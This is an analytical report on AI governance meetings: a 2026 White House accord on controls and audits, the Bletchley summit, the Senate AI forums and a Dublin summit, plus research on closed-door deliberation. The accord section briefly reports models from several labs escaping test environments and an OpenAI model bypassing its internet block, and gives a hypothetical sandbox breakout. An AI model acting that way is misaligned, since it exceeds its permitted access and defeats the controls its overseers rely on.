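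The drafter probably had more freedom where Trump had no fixed view, such as on whether the auditors' reports should go to a public body. A different author could have proposed sending them to one without attacking the president's policy.

The accord's title is one of the few phrases with a known history. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. It does not mean the greatly superhuman AI of the Asilomar principles. On the day of the lunch, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. Huang had been leading the push for it.

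### Four layers of control

The accord consists of one page of text and a page of signatures. In it, companies that train and deploy frontier models promise four layers of controls and audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
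2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a model under test breaks out of its isolated environment and reaches another company's server. The first layer should detect and stop it. If the alarm fails, the internal team should find out why, and the external auditor should notice if the team missed or downplayed something. The board committee hears from all of them, so a manager who wants to keep the launch date can't simply suppress the report.

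Mascellino connects the promise about hacking with a series of incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which their models got out of test environments. This was a real problem in 2026, and the drafter included it even though it was embarrassing at the time.

The design is familiar from banking and corporate accounting, and Zuckerberg knew a version of it first-hand. In 2019 Facebook, as Meta was then called, settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission. The settlement imposed a $5 billion penalty and required an independent privacy committee of the board, compliance officers and an outside assessor. Zuckerberg also had to certify personally that the company was complying, with civil and criminal penalties for a false statement. The accord has a similar committee and assessor but no penalties, and it had no timetable when the companies signed it.

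The accord also leaves the companies to develop the standards themselves, at regular meetings. Companies also choose their own financial auditors, but in the United States a public oversight board inspects the auditors of listed companies and sets the rules they follow. The four layers have no equivalent public oversight. The findings go to the board of directors, and none of the four requires a company to publish them. The accord nevertheless predicts that the arrangement will give the public confidence in the technology, according to the long extracts in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

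As in 2023, much of this was already normal practice. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, writes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. OpenAI, for example, had a board committee on safety before the lunch. Deutscher adds that such safeguards sometimes fail, citing an OpenAI model that bypassed the mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. Companies with all four layers in place committed only to keeping them and making them work, while any signatory without an outside auditor or an independent board committee had more to do.

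### The defence that it was a start

Zuckerberg told reporters outside the White House that the accord was a start and "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who disagreed with Zuckerberg about most of the policy, also called it "a start".

The accord's vague wording has some merit. The signatories had been quarrelling in public about whether AI might escape human control, and a text that took a side would have lost some of them. They could all accept outside audits. Once six companies have said in writing that audits are critical to safety, any of them will find it harder to tell Congress that audits are impractical. The accord even allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and its wording leaves room for a stricter government later.

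Amodei also had reasons to sign even if he thought the text insufficient. Refusing would have left Anthropic outside the meetings where the companies write the standards, when Trump had only just begun talking to Amodei. The two had first met in person at a dinner two days earlier. Amodei told reporters that by working with the president and the other companies "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

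But people can agree that something is a start without agreeing on what should follow it. Earlier that month, Huang had said there should be no new AI laws. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took as a claim that the job was done. Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei, by contrast, would have seen it as a start towards regulation. The more general Asilomar principles had the same difficulty, since people with opposite hopes could sign them.

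The phrase "the whole industry" also overstated who signed. The signatories were Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Brockman, Musk for xAI and Sundar Pichai for Google. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Most of the other guests who didn't sign run companies that make chips or business software, so promises about training frontier models would have made little sense for them. But Microsoft and Amazon both develop AI models, and both had signed the 2023 commitments. Their absence from the list shows that guests could attend without signing, but not whether the two companies found the accord too weak, too strong or too hurried.

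Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, and Meta had donated to projects the president supported. These donations may help explain why some executives had such easy access to the White House. They are a weaker explanation for the accord's wording, because Brockman did not write the draft, and Altman, who runs OpenAI, where Brockman is president, had asked for more regulation than the accord contains.

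### Texts that companies did not draft

Companies can change a text without writing it. In May 2026 Politico published a draft executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review powerful AI models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports, citing Craig McDonogh, who runs an advisory firm, that Trump was due to sign the draft in late May but postponed it after objections from industry, including from Sacks. The order he eventually signed gave the government 30 days.

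This is better evidence of industry influence than anything known about the September lunch, although here the government wrote the text. The leak lets outsiders compare two versions, see a specific change in the direction industry wanted, and name one of the people who objected. That meets much of Daniel Carpenter's test for capture. It doesn't show whether a 90-day review would have served the public better, since it might also have delayed useful models or security fixes.

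King Charles's meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, twelve days before the lunch, began without a draft from the companies. Besides Huang and Hassabis, the guests included Sarah Friar of OpenAI and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. BNN Bloomberg's *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026) reported that the King asked them to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide AI development. The meeting was a roundtable, not the signing of a negotiated pledge, and the Ditchley Foundation drew up the ten Dumfries House principles afterwards.

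A charity managed the drafting of the Dumfries House principles, which avoided the most obvious objection to the White House accord, that a company wrote the terms for itself and its competitors. But the principles were broad and no more demanding than the accord, whereas companies that signed Zuckerberg's page had at least promised to let an outsider check their controls.

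## Who was invited to Bletchley Park, the Senate forums and the Dublin summit

Critics of closed meetings often start with the guest list, because organisers tend to publish it and anyone can count the names. They assume that different guests would have discussed different things. This is plausible but hard to test, because an organiser who doesn't want to discuss a subject is unlikely to invite the people who care about it. If a summit includes no trade unions and doesn't discuss jobs, the reason may be that no union was there to raise the subject, or that the organiser ruled out both at the start.

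Dates can help separate the two explanations. Guests can't have set a programme that the organiser settled before inviting them, though they can still depart from it on the day. The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and it published enough documents beforehand to reconstruct most of the order of events. The US Senate forums allow another comparison, because their organisers kept a similar format but changed the guests each time.

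### The Bletchley guest list

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the governments and organisations that had confirmed they would attend. It has 120 entries besides the host country.

| Type | Entries | Based in Britain or the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | At least 34 |
| Industry | 40 | 30 |
| Governments | 27 | 1, besides the host |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | Not applicable |

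Industry therefore had a third of the entries, a large share but well short of the majority that some critics implied. However, the entries are organisations, and some sent more than one person. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

The heading "academia and civil society" is also rather loose. It covers the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body whose chair, Matt Clifford, was organising the summit, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company. Seventeen of the 46 entries are universities or parts of them, including three from Oxford. On a rough count, seven are groups that mainly work on rights and present harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, and about as many mainly study or fund work on catastrophic risks.

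No trade union appears on the list. Two associations, techUK and the Frontier Model Forum, represented businesses alongside the companies' own executives.

Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that Vidushi Marda, who is based in Bangalore and attended for the nonprofit REAL ML, asked why the civil society guests at a global conversation came mostly from the United States and Britain. At least 34 of the 46 academic and civil society entries on the list are indeed British or American. The range of governments was wider. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* names nine countries at the summit, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, where richer countries had mostly discussed AI policy until then.

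### The order of invitations and themes

The summit's main documents and events came in this order:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September | The government publishes five objectives |
| 25 September | It publishes an introduction that sets the scope |
| 11 and 12 October | The Alan Turing Institute and the British Academy hold consultation events |
| 16 October | The government publishes the programme; a draft declaration carries the same date |
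| 17 October | techUK holds a consultation event |
| 25 October | The Royal Society holds another; officials aim to finish the declaration |
| 30 October | More than 100 organisations and individuals publish a critical open letter |
| 31 October | The guest list is public |
| 1 November | The summit opens and the government releases the declaration |

The UK government had already invited key countries and the organisations building frontier models when it announced the summit's objectives, according to techUK's *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions*. The government said in the announcement that the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had also held a roundtable with a cross-section of civil society groups the week before. This gave the groups some chance to comment early, but attending the roundtable did not mean they were invited to the summit.

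The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) narrowed the subject to two kinds of risk, misuse (for example, using AI to plan a biological attack or a cyberattack) and loss of control over advanced systems. It acknowledged misinformation, bias and mass automation as wider risks, but the government thought that existing international bodies and national policies could deal with them best.

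Three weeks later, on 16 October, the UK government published a programme with a wider scope. It had eight roundtables. The first three covered misuse, sudden jumps in capability and loss of control, but the fourth covered the effects of frontier AI on society, including bias, election disruption and global inequality. The other four were about what companies, governments, the international community and scientists should do.

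Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told Perrigo that the scope seemed to have shifted late in the process to include nearer-term risks. The documents support her impression but don't explain the shift. The open letter came out two weeks after the programme, so it can't have been the cause. Civil society groups may have persuaded Donelan in August, or other governments may have insisted on it. A week after the summit, Clifford told MPs that how broadly to think about safety had been one of the hardest things to agree on, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

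Mass automation was among the risks that the September document left to other forums. The other subjects came back in the eight roundtables, but none of the roundtable descriptions mentions work.

The government had promised that the four consultation events would feed directly into its planning. But two of them took place after it had published the programme, and the last, at the Royal Society, was on the day officials hoped to finish the declaration. People at that last event could still influence how ministers thought about AI, but they had little chance of changing what the summit covered.

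### How the declaration changed before the summit

The guests at the roundtables had no chance to amend the Bletchley Declaration, because governments had negotiated it beforehand and Britain announced it as the summit opened. According to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), Britain had circulated a draft to attendees by mid-October, and officials aimed to agree the final wording by 25 October. Those attendees may have included companies and charities, but only the 28 countries and the European Union signed the declaration.

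Milligan and Deutsch quoted enough of the draft to compare it with the published declaration:

| Draft of 16 October | Published declaration |
|---|---|
| The "most significant" risks arise from intentional misuse or problems of control | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
| AI systems may seek more influence and less human control | Problems of control relate to "alignment with human intent" |
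| Catastrophic harm could come from models' "most dangerous capabilities" | It could come from their "most significant capabilities" |
| AI "must be" designed to be human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible | It "should be" |

Most of these edits made the text milder. They kept the reference to catastrophic harm but removed the idea of an AI system seeking influence for itself. The critics who thought the summit focused too much on such scenarios might have welcomed that cut, as might a company that found the language alarmist or a government that found it speculative. Nobody has published who asked for it.

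The European Commission pushed for a process of international collaboration on frontier AI and wanted any agreement to fit its own AI legislation. Clifford told MPs that even the definition of frontier AI had been contentious, and that the negotiators had to keep the text fairly general. He later said in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, that the organisers had always expected the global part of the agreement to be "thin" and hoped to get some shared language on paper while China was willing to talk.

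Inviting a broader list of governments therefore probably made the declaration vaguer. On the second day, the organisers dealt with the same difficulty by limiting who attended one of the sessions. In a session chaired by Donelan, ministers from all the participating countries, including China, agreed to commission a scientific report on AI. Sunak meanwhile chaired a separate session for "like-minded" governments and AI companies about testing models before release. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had decided early on that it would never be appropriate to discuss such intrusive security testing with China.

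This is unusually good evidence that a guest list can change what people discuss, because it comes from an organiser explaining the choice. But in Clifford's account, the organisers chose the subject first. They wanted a session on testing, and left out a government because they thought they couldn't hold one with it present.

### The open letter of 30 October

Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, coordinated the open letter to Sunak with the Open Rights Group and the TUC, the British union federation. The letter called the summit "a closed door event" and a missed opportunity, as its organisers reported in Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. It argued that the communities and workers most affected by AI had been marginalised while the companies building frontier systems sought to shape the rules. Its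 examples of harms that people already suffered were being fired by an algorithm, being unfairly profiled for a loan, and predictive policing.

The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty and many unions. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also names two critics from within the field: Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council.

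Two of the signatories, AI Now and Mozilla, were connected with organisations on the guest list, so the letter fairly described civil society involvement as "selective and limited". A statement from the Open Rights Group went further, saying the government had excluded "critical expert and activist voices", which was true of many but not all such people.

The UK government doesn't seem to have replied to the letter directly. By the next day, it had updated a summary of its consultation before the summit. The summary described 24 events, most of them attended by ministers, and recorded concerns about bias, deepfakes and the effect of AI on jobs. The government did not claim that the participants agreed, and it included some views that only one person had expressed. The summary is a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody listened, but not to the charge that unions had no seat where they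 could challenge the companies.

The better defence was the one the government had made in September, that other forums were already dealing with bias and the other social risks. This resembles Paul Berg's argument for the narrow programme at Asilomar in 1975. The government's defence has some force on human rights, because the Council of Europe was already negotiating the AI treaty it adopted in 2024. It is weaker on jobs, because an OECD working group could study automation but couldn't bring a union leader into a meeting with the prime minister and the heads of the main AI companies, as Bletchley could have done.

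### What the roundtables discussed

Reporters couldn't attend the roundtables, although the chairs gave short livestreamed accounts afterwards. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains written summaries, which the government discussed with the eight chairs. Industry had 40 entries, but nobody from a company chaired a session. Four of the chairs were ministers or government scientists, and the rest came from research institutions and nonprofits.

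Three subjects show how loosely the guest list and the discussion were connected.

The campaign group Pause AI, which wanted companies to pause training more powerful models, was protesting outside the gate. Inside, the roundtable on loss of control considered greater restrictions on, "or potentially even a pause in, some aspects" of frontier development. Either someone else raised the idea or the chair thought it worth recording. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised an open letter in March calling for a pause, was on the guest list, so the proposal could have been made inside even though Pause AI was excluded.

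Open-source AI had many supporters at the summit, whose invitees included Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla. The summary of the roundtable on sudden jumps in capability includes arguments for and against releasing models openly. But Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Perrigo that the summit had covered too many topics for people to reach much more agreement on the issue.

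No roundtable covered work, and no union was there to raise it. None of the eight summaries mentions job losses or the treatment of workers. The chair's summary of the whole summit refers to people getting the skills to benefit from newly created jobs, but that is a rather different concern. The omission meets the test for a subject kept off an agenda, because unions had tried to raise the subject and the government had named it in September before leaving it to others. A union guest would very likely have talked about work on the day, but the programme had already left it out, so the decision about scope seems to have mattered more than the choice of guests.

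The guests did push the discussion towards present harms in general. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the roundtable on society. Its summary describes the effects of AI on democracy, human rights and equality as an "existential threat", a term that others at the summit used for human extinction. According to the chair's summary of the whole summit, participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and many wanted governments to tackle current harms as urgently as future ones.

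Some of the sharpest criticism of the companies came from one of the 28 governments, which a count of attendees by type would not show. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, said that hearing the companies describe their safety policies was "a bit like school kids marking their own homework", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*. She also wanted unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits.

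On the first evening some of the civil society guests issued their own statement, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute as *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). Seven organisations and five individuals, including Schaake, signed it. They asked governments to enforce existing laws and to regulate proven harms, such as discriminatory decisions about welfare benefits, without waiting for more research on frontier models. They also pointed out that they were "a limited few" and couldn't speak for everyone affected.

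Attending let them make this argument in person. Kak returned on the second day and warned leaders and company heads about the concentration of power in a few firms (AI Now Institute, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). But Marda told Perrigo that being there didn't help much, because most of the important decisions were still "pretty opaque to us". The statement's signatories had to publish their own text because they could not change the official one.

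### The nine Senate forums

No unions were at the Bletchley Park summit when it opened, but several attended a US Senate forum on AI and the workforce that day. The guests included people from the Communications Workers of America, National Nurses United and the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE, and unions had about a third of the seats. The AFL-CIO, which signed the letter to Sunak, had sent its president to the first Senate forum seven weeks earlier.

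Schumer had named most of the forums' topics in a speech in June, so here too the organisers chose the subjects before the guests. Each forum after the first had its own theme:

- innovation;
- the workforce;
- high-impact uses, such as in health care and lending;
- elections and democracy;
- privacy and liability;
- transparency, intellectual property and copyright;
- long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios";
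- national security.

The mix of guests varied a great deal. About half of the 22 people at the first forum were current or former heads of technology companies, although three union leaders and several civil rights advocates also came. The mix differed most between the workforce forum and the December forum on national security. Tech Policy Press, a US news and analysis site that tracked the guest lists, recorded 21 guests at the December forum. Two came from civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one from a union, the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers. Most of the others were defence contractors, technology executives, investors, former officials and think-tank analysts. They included representatives of Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, which sell to the military.

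Some of this difference is reasonable, because the people who build military AI systems know things about them that a charity doesn't. But governments also use AI for national security surveillance, and the people being watched have little means of finding out or objecting. Two civil liberties advocates could raise the problem, but they could easily run out of time because they shared the discussion with the union president and eighteen other guests.

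Schumer and the other organisers kept reporters out of the discussions. Senators could attend the first forum but had to submit their questions in writing. This rule was odd for a meeting meant to inform legislators, because it gave them a smaller part in the conversation than the people they might regulate, but it did prevent the five-minute performances that Schumer complained about in hearings. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that executives could speak to senators without facing hard questions in public. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away.

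Schumer's office published guests' written statements from the second forum on, so anyone can read what the ACLU or a defence company wanted to tell the senators, but not how anyone replied. The forum on long-term risks received statements from Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to be lethal by default, and from Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur who thinks such fears are overblown. Counting guests by sector would reveal very little of that disagreement.

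### The Senate roadmap and the shadow report

In May 2024 the four senators published a policy roadmap. Its eight policy sections match the eight themed forums, in the same order.

The sections vary in how much they ask for. The most definite proposal is to raise federal spending on AI research outside defence to at least $32 billion a year, the figure that Eric Schmidt reportedly proposed at the first forum. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired, recommended the same amount in 2021, so the senators could have taken the number from its report even if he had never attended. The forum may have reminded them of it or convinced them that it had support.

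The workforce section is softer, encouraging companies and government to consult workers and unions as they develop and deploy AI, and supporting legislation on training. Unions had a third of the seats at their forum, which may have helped them secure a place in the text, but they did not get a proposal as specific as the research budget. The national security section is mostly about building up the government's capability and expertise, though it also suggests that Congress consider writing the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law. On long-term risks, the senators asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, which left open the main dispute between people like Bourgon and Ng.

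The roadmap also supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and suggested considering a ban on social scoring, so it included more than the industry's requests. But most of its recommendations were for Senate committees to consider, explore or develop something, and each committee could ignore them.

A group of advocacy organisations, including AI Now, answered that month with a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They thought the senators had put public investment in AI ahead of enforceable protections, and they pointed to research and proposals on issues such as labour, civil rights, competition and the environment. The senators had already heard much of this, since critics of the industry had attended several forums. The groups' complaint was therefore mainly that the senators had not reflected these arguments in their own document.

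The organisers of the Senate forums had to find wording that two Democrats and two Republicans could all sign, so a fairer guest list alone would probably not have produced a much different roadmap. Even if every guest had supported strict liability or strong new union rights, the Republicans would have been hard to persuade. More critics in the room might still have changed the roadmap's emphasis.

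### The Dublin summit of October 2026

Neither Bletchley nor the Senate gave outsiders a record of who spoke and for how long. The Irish government published an agenda for the International AI Summit in Dublin, planned for 14 October 2026, so people could at least count the speaking slots. *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) reported an analysis of that agenda shortly before the event.

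Company executives and business groups had 37 of the 45 speaking slots, or 82%. Three European commissioners, the Irish prime minister and three other Irish ministers had seven, and a trade unionist had the remaining one. No speaker came from a charity or rights group, and the agenda listed none as an academic.

The imbalance here evidently affected who was there to speak on a subject. The panel on AI in health care had speakers from three pharmaceutical companies and an Irish firm that uses AI to discover peptides, but nobody from a health authority and nobody representing patients. It could explain well how AI speeds up the search for drugs, but was less likely to ask whether hospitals should buy the drugs or what happens when an AI system misreads a scan.

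In July, unions publicly criticised the lack of worker representation, including on a planned panel about AI in the workplace. In response, the organisers added a representative of the Communications Workers' Union to a session called "The Changing World of Work". The session was to last ten minutes, and the union would share it with Technology Ireland, an employers' group.

The unions in Dublin won only a small concession, but they did better than those at Bletchley, perhaps because they complained three months before the event instead of two days before. In a separate protest, John Bohan of the Communications Workers' Union helped organise a two-day Workers' AI Counter Summit with groups including Oxfam and ARTICLE 19. He said it would better represent what workers and communities experience.

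The organisers expected about 1,500 invited guests in Dublin, ten times as many as at Bletchley, but did not publish the guest list. People could therefore count the speakers but not the audience, the reverse of Bletchley. The audience mattered because Ireland was then chairing the final negotiations among European governments on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law that critics call deregulation. At least three commissioners and an undisclosed number of European officials were due to attend, as were speakers from five of the six companies that had signed the White House accord two weeks earlier.

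An executive without a speaking slot could still make a case to these officials over coffee, and a charity could have done the same if invited. A published guest list would show who had that chance, but not what anyone said or whether the summit changed the law. The organisers may simply have wanted to advertise Ireland to companies that pay a large part of its taxes, and so meant to fill the stage with executives.

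### Seats, speaking time and drafting

A head count is most useful for showing that a group was absent. It can establish that no union attended Bletchley and that only one attended the Senate's national security forum. Once every group has someone present, a head count is much less informative, partly because the sector people work in is a poor guide to what they think.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day at Bletchley, described three camps in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Some participants feared human extinction. Others, with Meta prominent among them, were optimistic about the technology and thought its dangers fairly mild. Martin and others in between saw a set of separate problems that governments could manage. Participants in the same official category could belong to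 different camps. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Connor Leahy of the safety company Conjecture both counted as industry, though Leahy believed that AI posed a serious existential threat and Meta argued the opposite. Replacing one with the other would have changed the discussion considerably without changing the number of industry participants.

Speaking time is a better measure of who could influence a discussion, but a minister who speaks one sentence can matter more than an executive with a panel, because the minister can refuse to sign the outcome text. Agendas also record only planned speaking time, and much of the persuasion happens outside the sessions.

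Neither measure shows who controlled the wording. At Bletchley, 46 academic and civil society organisations had places at the summit, but governments had already negotiated its declaration. In Washington, more than 150 guests advised four senators, who then wrote the roadmap with their staff. Adding ten unions to either guest list would have improved the discussion of work but given none of them a vote on the text. Knowing which government asked to change "dangerous" to "significant" would be more useful for identifying who influenced the wording at Bletchley than counting the guests again.

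## Does privacy make experts more candid?

Organisers often claim that experts speak more candidly in closed meetings. Schumer called the talk at the first Senate forum "unvarnished", for example, but nobody outside the room could check. The claim implies that the same people are franker about the same subject in private than in public. Researchers have made such comparisons for central bankers and business lobbyists, but apparently not for AI experts.

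### Stasavage's model of open and closed bargaining

The political scientist David Stasavage used a game-theoretic model, which works out how people would behave if each responded sensibly to what the others want and know. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, was responding to demands that international organisations open their negotiations to outside scrutiny. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

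1. A group of constituents sends a representative to bargain with another side. They don't know whether the representative shares their aims or privately leans towards the other side.
2. The representative can offer a compromise or take a hard line. A hard line may win better terms, but it may also wreck the talks. The representative knows more than the constituents about which is wiser.
3. If the doors are open, the constituents see every offer. A disloyal representative would be happy to compromise, so a compromise looks suspicious. A loyal representative who wants to keep the job may therefore take a hard line even when a compromise would serve the constituents better. This is posturing.
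4. If the doors are closed, the constituents see only the final deal. A loyal representative can compromise without arousing so much suspicion, but a disloyal one can give ground for private reasons and blame the other side's stubbornness.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a compromise is worth 6 to the constituents. A hard line is worth 10 if it works and nothing if it fails. It works 40% of the time, so it is worth 4 on average. In private, a loyal representative compromises, while a disloyal one accepts a deal worth only 1. In public, both take the hard line to look loyal.

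| Representative | Value to constituents, open doors | Value to constituents, closed doors |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 4 | 6 |
| Disloyal | 4 | 1 |

Opening the meeting lowers the constituents' payoff by 2 if their representative is loyal and raises it by 3 if the representative is disloyal. With these numbers, they should want an open meeting if they think the chance of disloyalty is above 40%. A voter who suspects that the officials at an AI roundtable hope to work for the companies has a good reason to want a transcript, even if it makes agreement harder.

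Representatives may also posture to look skilful. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, John Fingleton and Michael Raith modelled negotiators whose constituents are unsure of their ability. In the model, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively in public to hide their weakness, which makes delay or breakdown more likely. Fingleton and Raith concluded that bargaining behind closed doors is more efficient.

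These models include costs and benefits only for people represented in the negotiations, so they don't show that a private compromise between two AI companies benefits anyone but the companies' shareholders.

Many guests at AI meetings come as individual experts and have no constituents to satisfy, but they do have reputations to protect. An expert who fears looking foolish may keep quiet about a half-formed doubt. The best evidence on this comes from the officials who set American interest rates.

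### The transcripts nobody expected

The Federal Open Market Committee of the US Federal Reserve has 19 members, of whom 12 can vote at any one time. It normally meets eight times a year. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then destroyed the tapes. In October 1993, while the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had first typed up almost every word and kept the typescripts.

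The Federal Reserve quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The episode is a good natural experiment because the members hadn't expected the change and hadn't made it to improve their discussions. Researchers can compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they knew the public would read the transcripts.

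At each meeting in the period that researchers have studied most, the members first discussed the economy. Greenspan then proposed an interest rate, the others gave their views, and the voting members voted. Meade (2005) read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each speaker agreed with the proposal. When giving their views on it, members without a vote disagreed with the rate 19.3% of the time and voting members 11.8%. The abstract of the article, *The FOMC*, puts disagreement in the committee's discussions higher, at about 30%, and formal dissent at only 7.5%. The size of the gap depends on what one counts, but some disagreement clearly did not show up in the votes.

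In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used these records to test whether publication made members more reluctant to disagree. In their model, committee members want to make the right decision but also care what outsiders think of their competence, so they may hold back doubts in public that they would voice in private.

Consistent with the model, members were less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposal after 1993. This held when Meade and Stasavage accounted for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's own inflation forecasts. In their 2004 working paper, they found the same reluctance in discussions of the committee's "bias", its signal about where rates might go next.

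They also ran two checks. The committee published its members' votes both before and after 1993, so releasing the transcripts shouldn't have affected voting, and it didn't. As expected, members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it, since readers would now see the inconsistency.

### More preparation and more conformity

Meade and Stasavage compared the committee before and after the change, so anything else that altered its discussions around 1993 could have affected their result. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tried to deal with this by comparing newcomers with veterans. Outsiders know less about newcomers' abilities, so newcomers have more to gain or lose from a public record. If concern for reputation explains the change in discussions, newcomers should have changed their behavior more than veterans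 did.

Hansen and colleagues focused on the 19 members serving in October 1993 and followed them for about four years on either side of that date. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used an algorithm that groups words into topics to estimate what each person was talking about. They analysed the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, separately from the discussion of policy, in which members respond to the chairman and each other.

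The table gives each change as a percentage of the average before November 1993. The last column shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve.

| Measure | Average change | Newcomer compared with veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements made, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
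| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated probability of agreeing with the chairman | −1% (not statistically significant) | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, newcomers cited more data and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans, which Hansen and colleagues interpret as better preparation. In the policy discussion, newcomers asked fewer questions, covered a narrower range of topics and sounded more like everyone else, which suggests conformity.

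The 3.5% in the last row is a larger effect than it looks. It is a percentage of the probability of agreement, which was already high, so it amounts to about three percentage points. That is roughly a fifth of the estimated probability of disagreement before the change, which averaged about 14%.

This is still weaker evidence of lost candour than the fall in questions. The algorithm estimated agreement from the topics people discussed. When Hansen and colleagues ran the same comparison with Meade and Stasavage's record of who had actually disagreed, the result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. For the committee as a whole, their estimate of disagreement barely changed.

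The other results also need some caution. After 1993 the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions and exaggerated the average fall in the number of statements. The comparison between newcomers and veterans deserves more weight partly because editing should have affected both groups. Hansen and colleagues also repeated their test with a false date, October 1990, when nothing had happened, and mostly found no effect, as expected. But the difference between newcomers and veterans in citing numbers during the economic discussion was about as large as with the real date, though not statistically significant. Some of the apparent gain in preparation may therefore have had another cause.

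Meade and Stasavage worried that publication had allowed Greenspan's views to dominate the committee. Hansen and colleagues found that, after publication, newcomers' choice of topics had more influence on what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, went on to discuss. They took this as a sign that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. Neither team measured whether the committee set better or worse interest rates, so a defender of closed meetings can fairly cite the studies as evidence that publication reduced open argument, but not that it led to worse decisions.

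### Lobbyists in public and in private

Central bankers share a public mandate, so studying them reveals little about people who come to a meeting to protect a business. The political scientist Daniel Naurin studied business lobbyists because they seemed the least likely people to talk about the common good in private.

*Backstage behaviour?* (Naurin, 2007) tested two competing theories about publicity. One, summed up by Elster's phrase "civilizing force of hypocrisy", holds that publicity makes people appeal to the public interest and not just their own. The other holds that it makes problems harder to solve and drives the parties further apart.

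For the book *Deliberation behind closed doors*, Naurin interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about how they would act in different scenarios, and read previously confidential lobbying letters. Naurin found that the civilising effect of publicity was overrated, because lobbyists had to adapt to the norms of the forum even behind closed doors.

This makes sense because an official who changes a rule after reading a lobbyist's letter has to give colleagues and superiors a reason, and "this company would make more money" is a poor one. A lobbyist who wants results will give a better reason, such as jobs or consumer safety, whether or not a journalist ever sees the letter.

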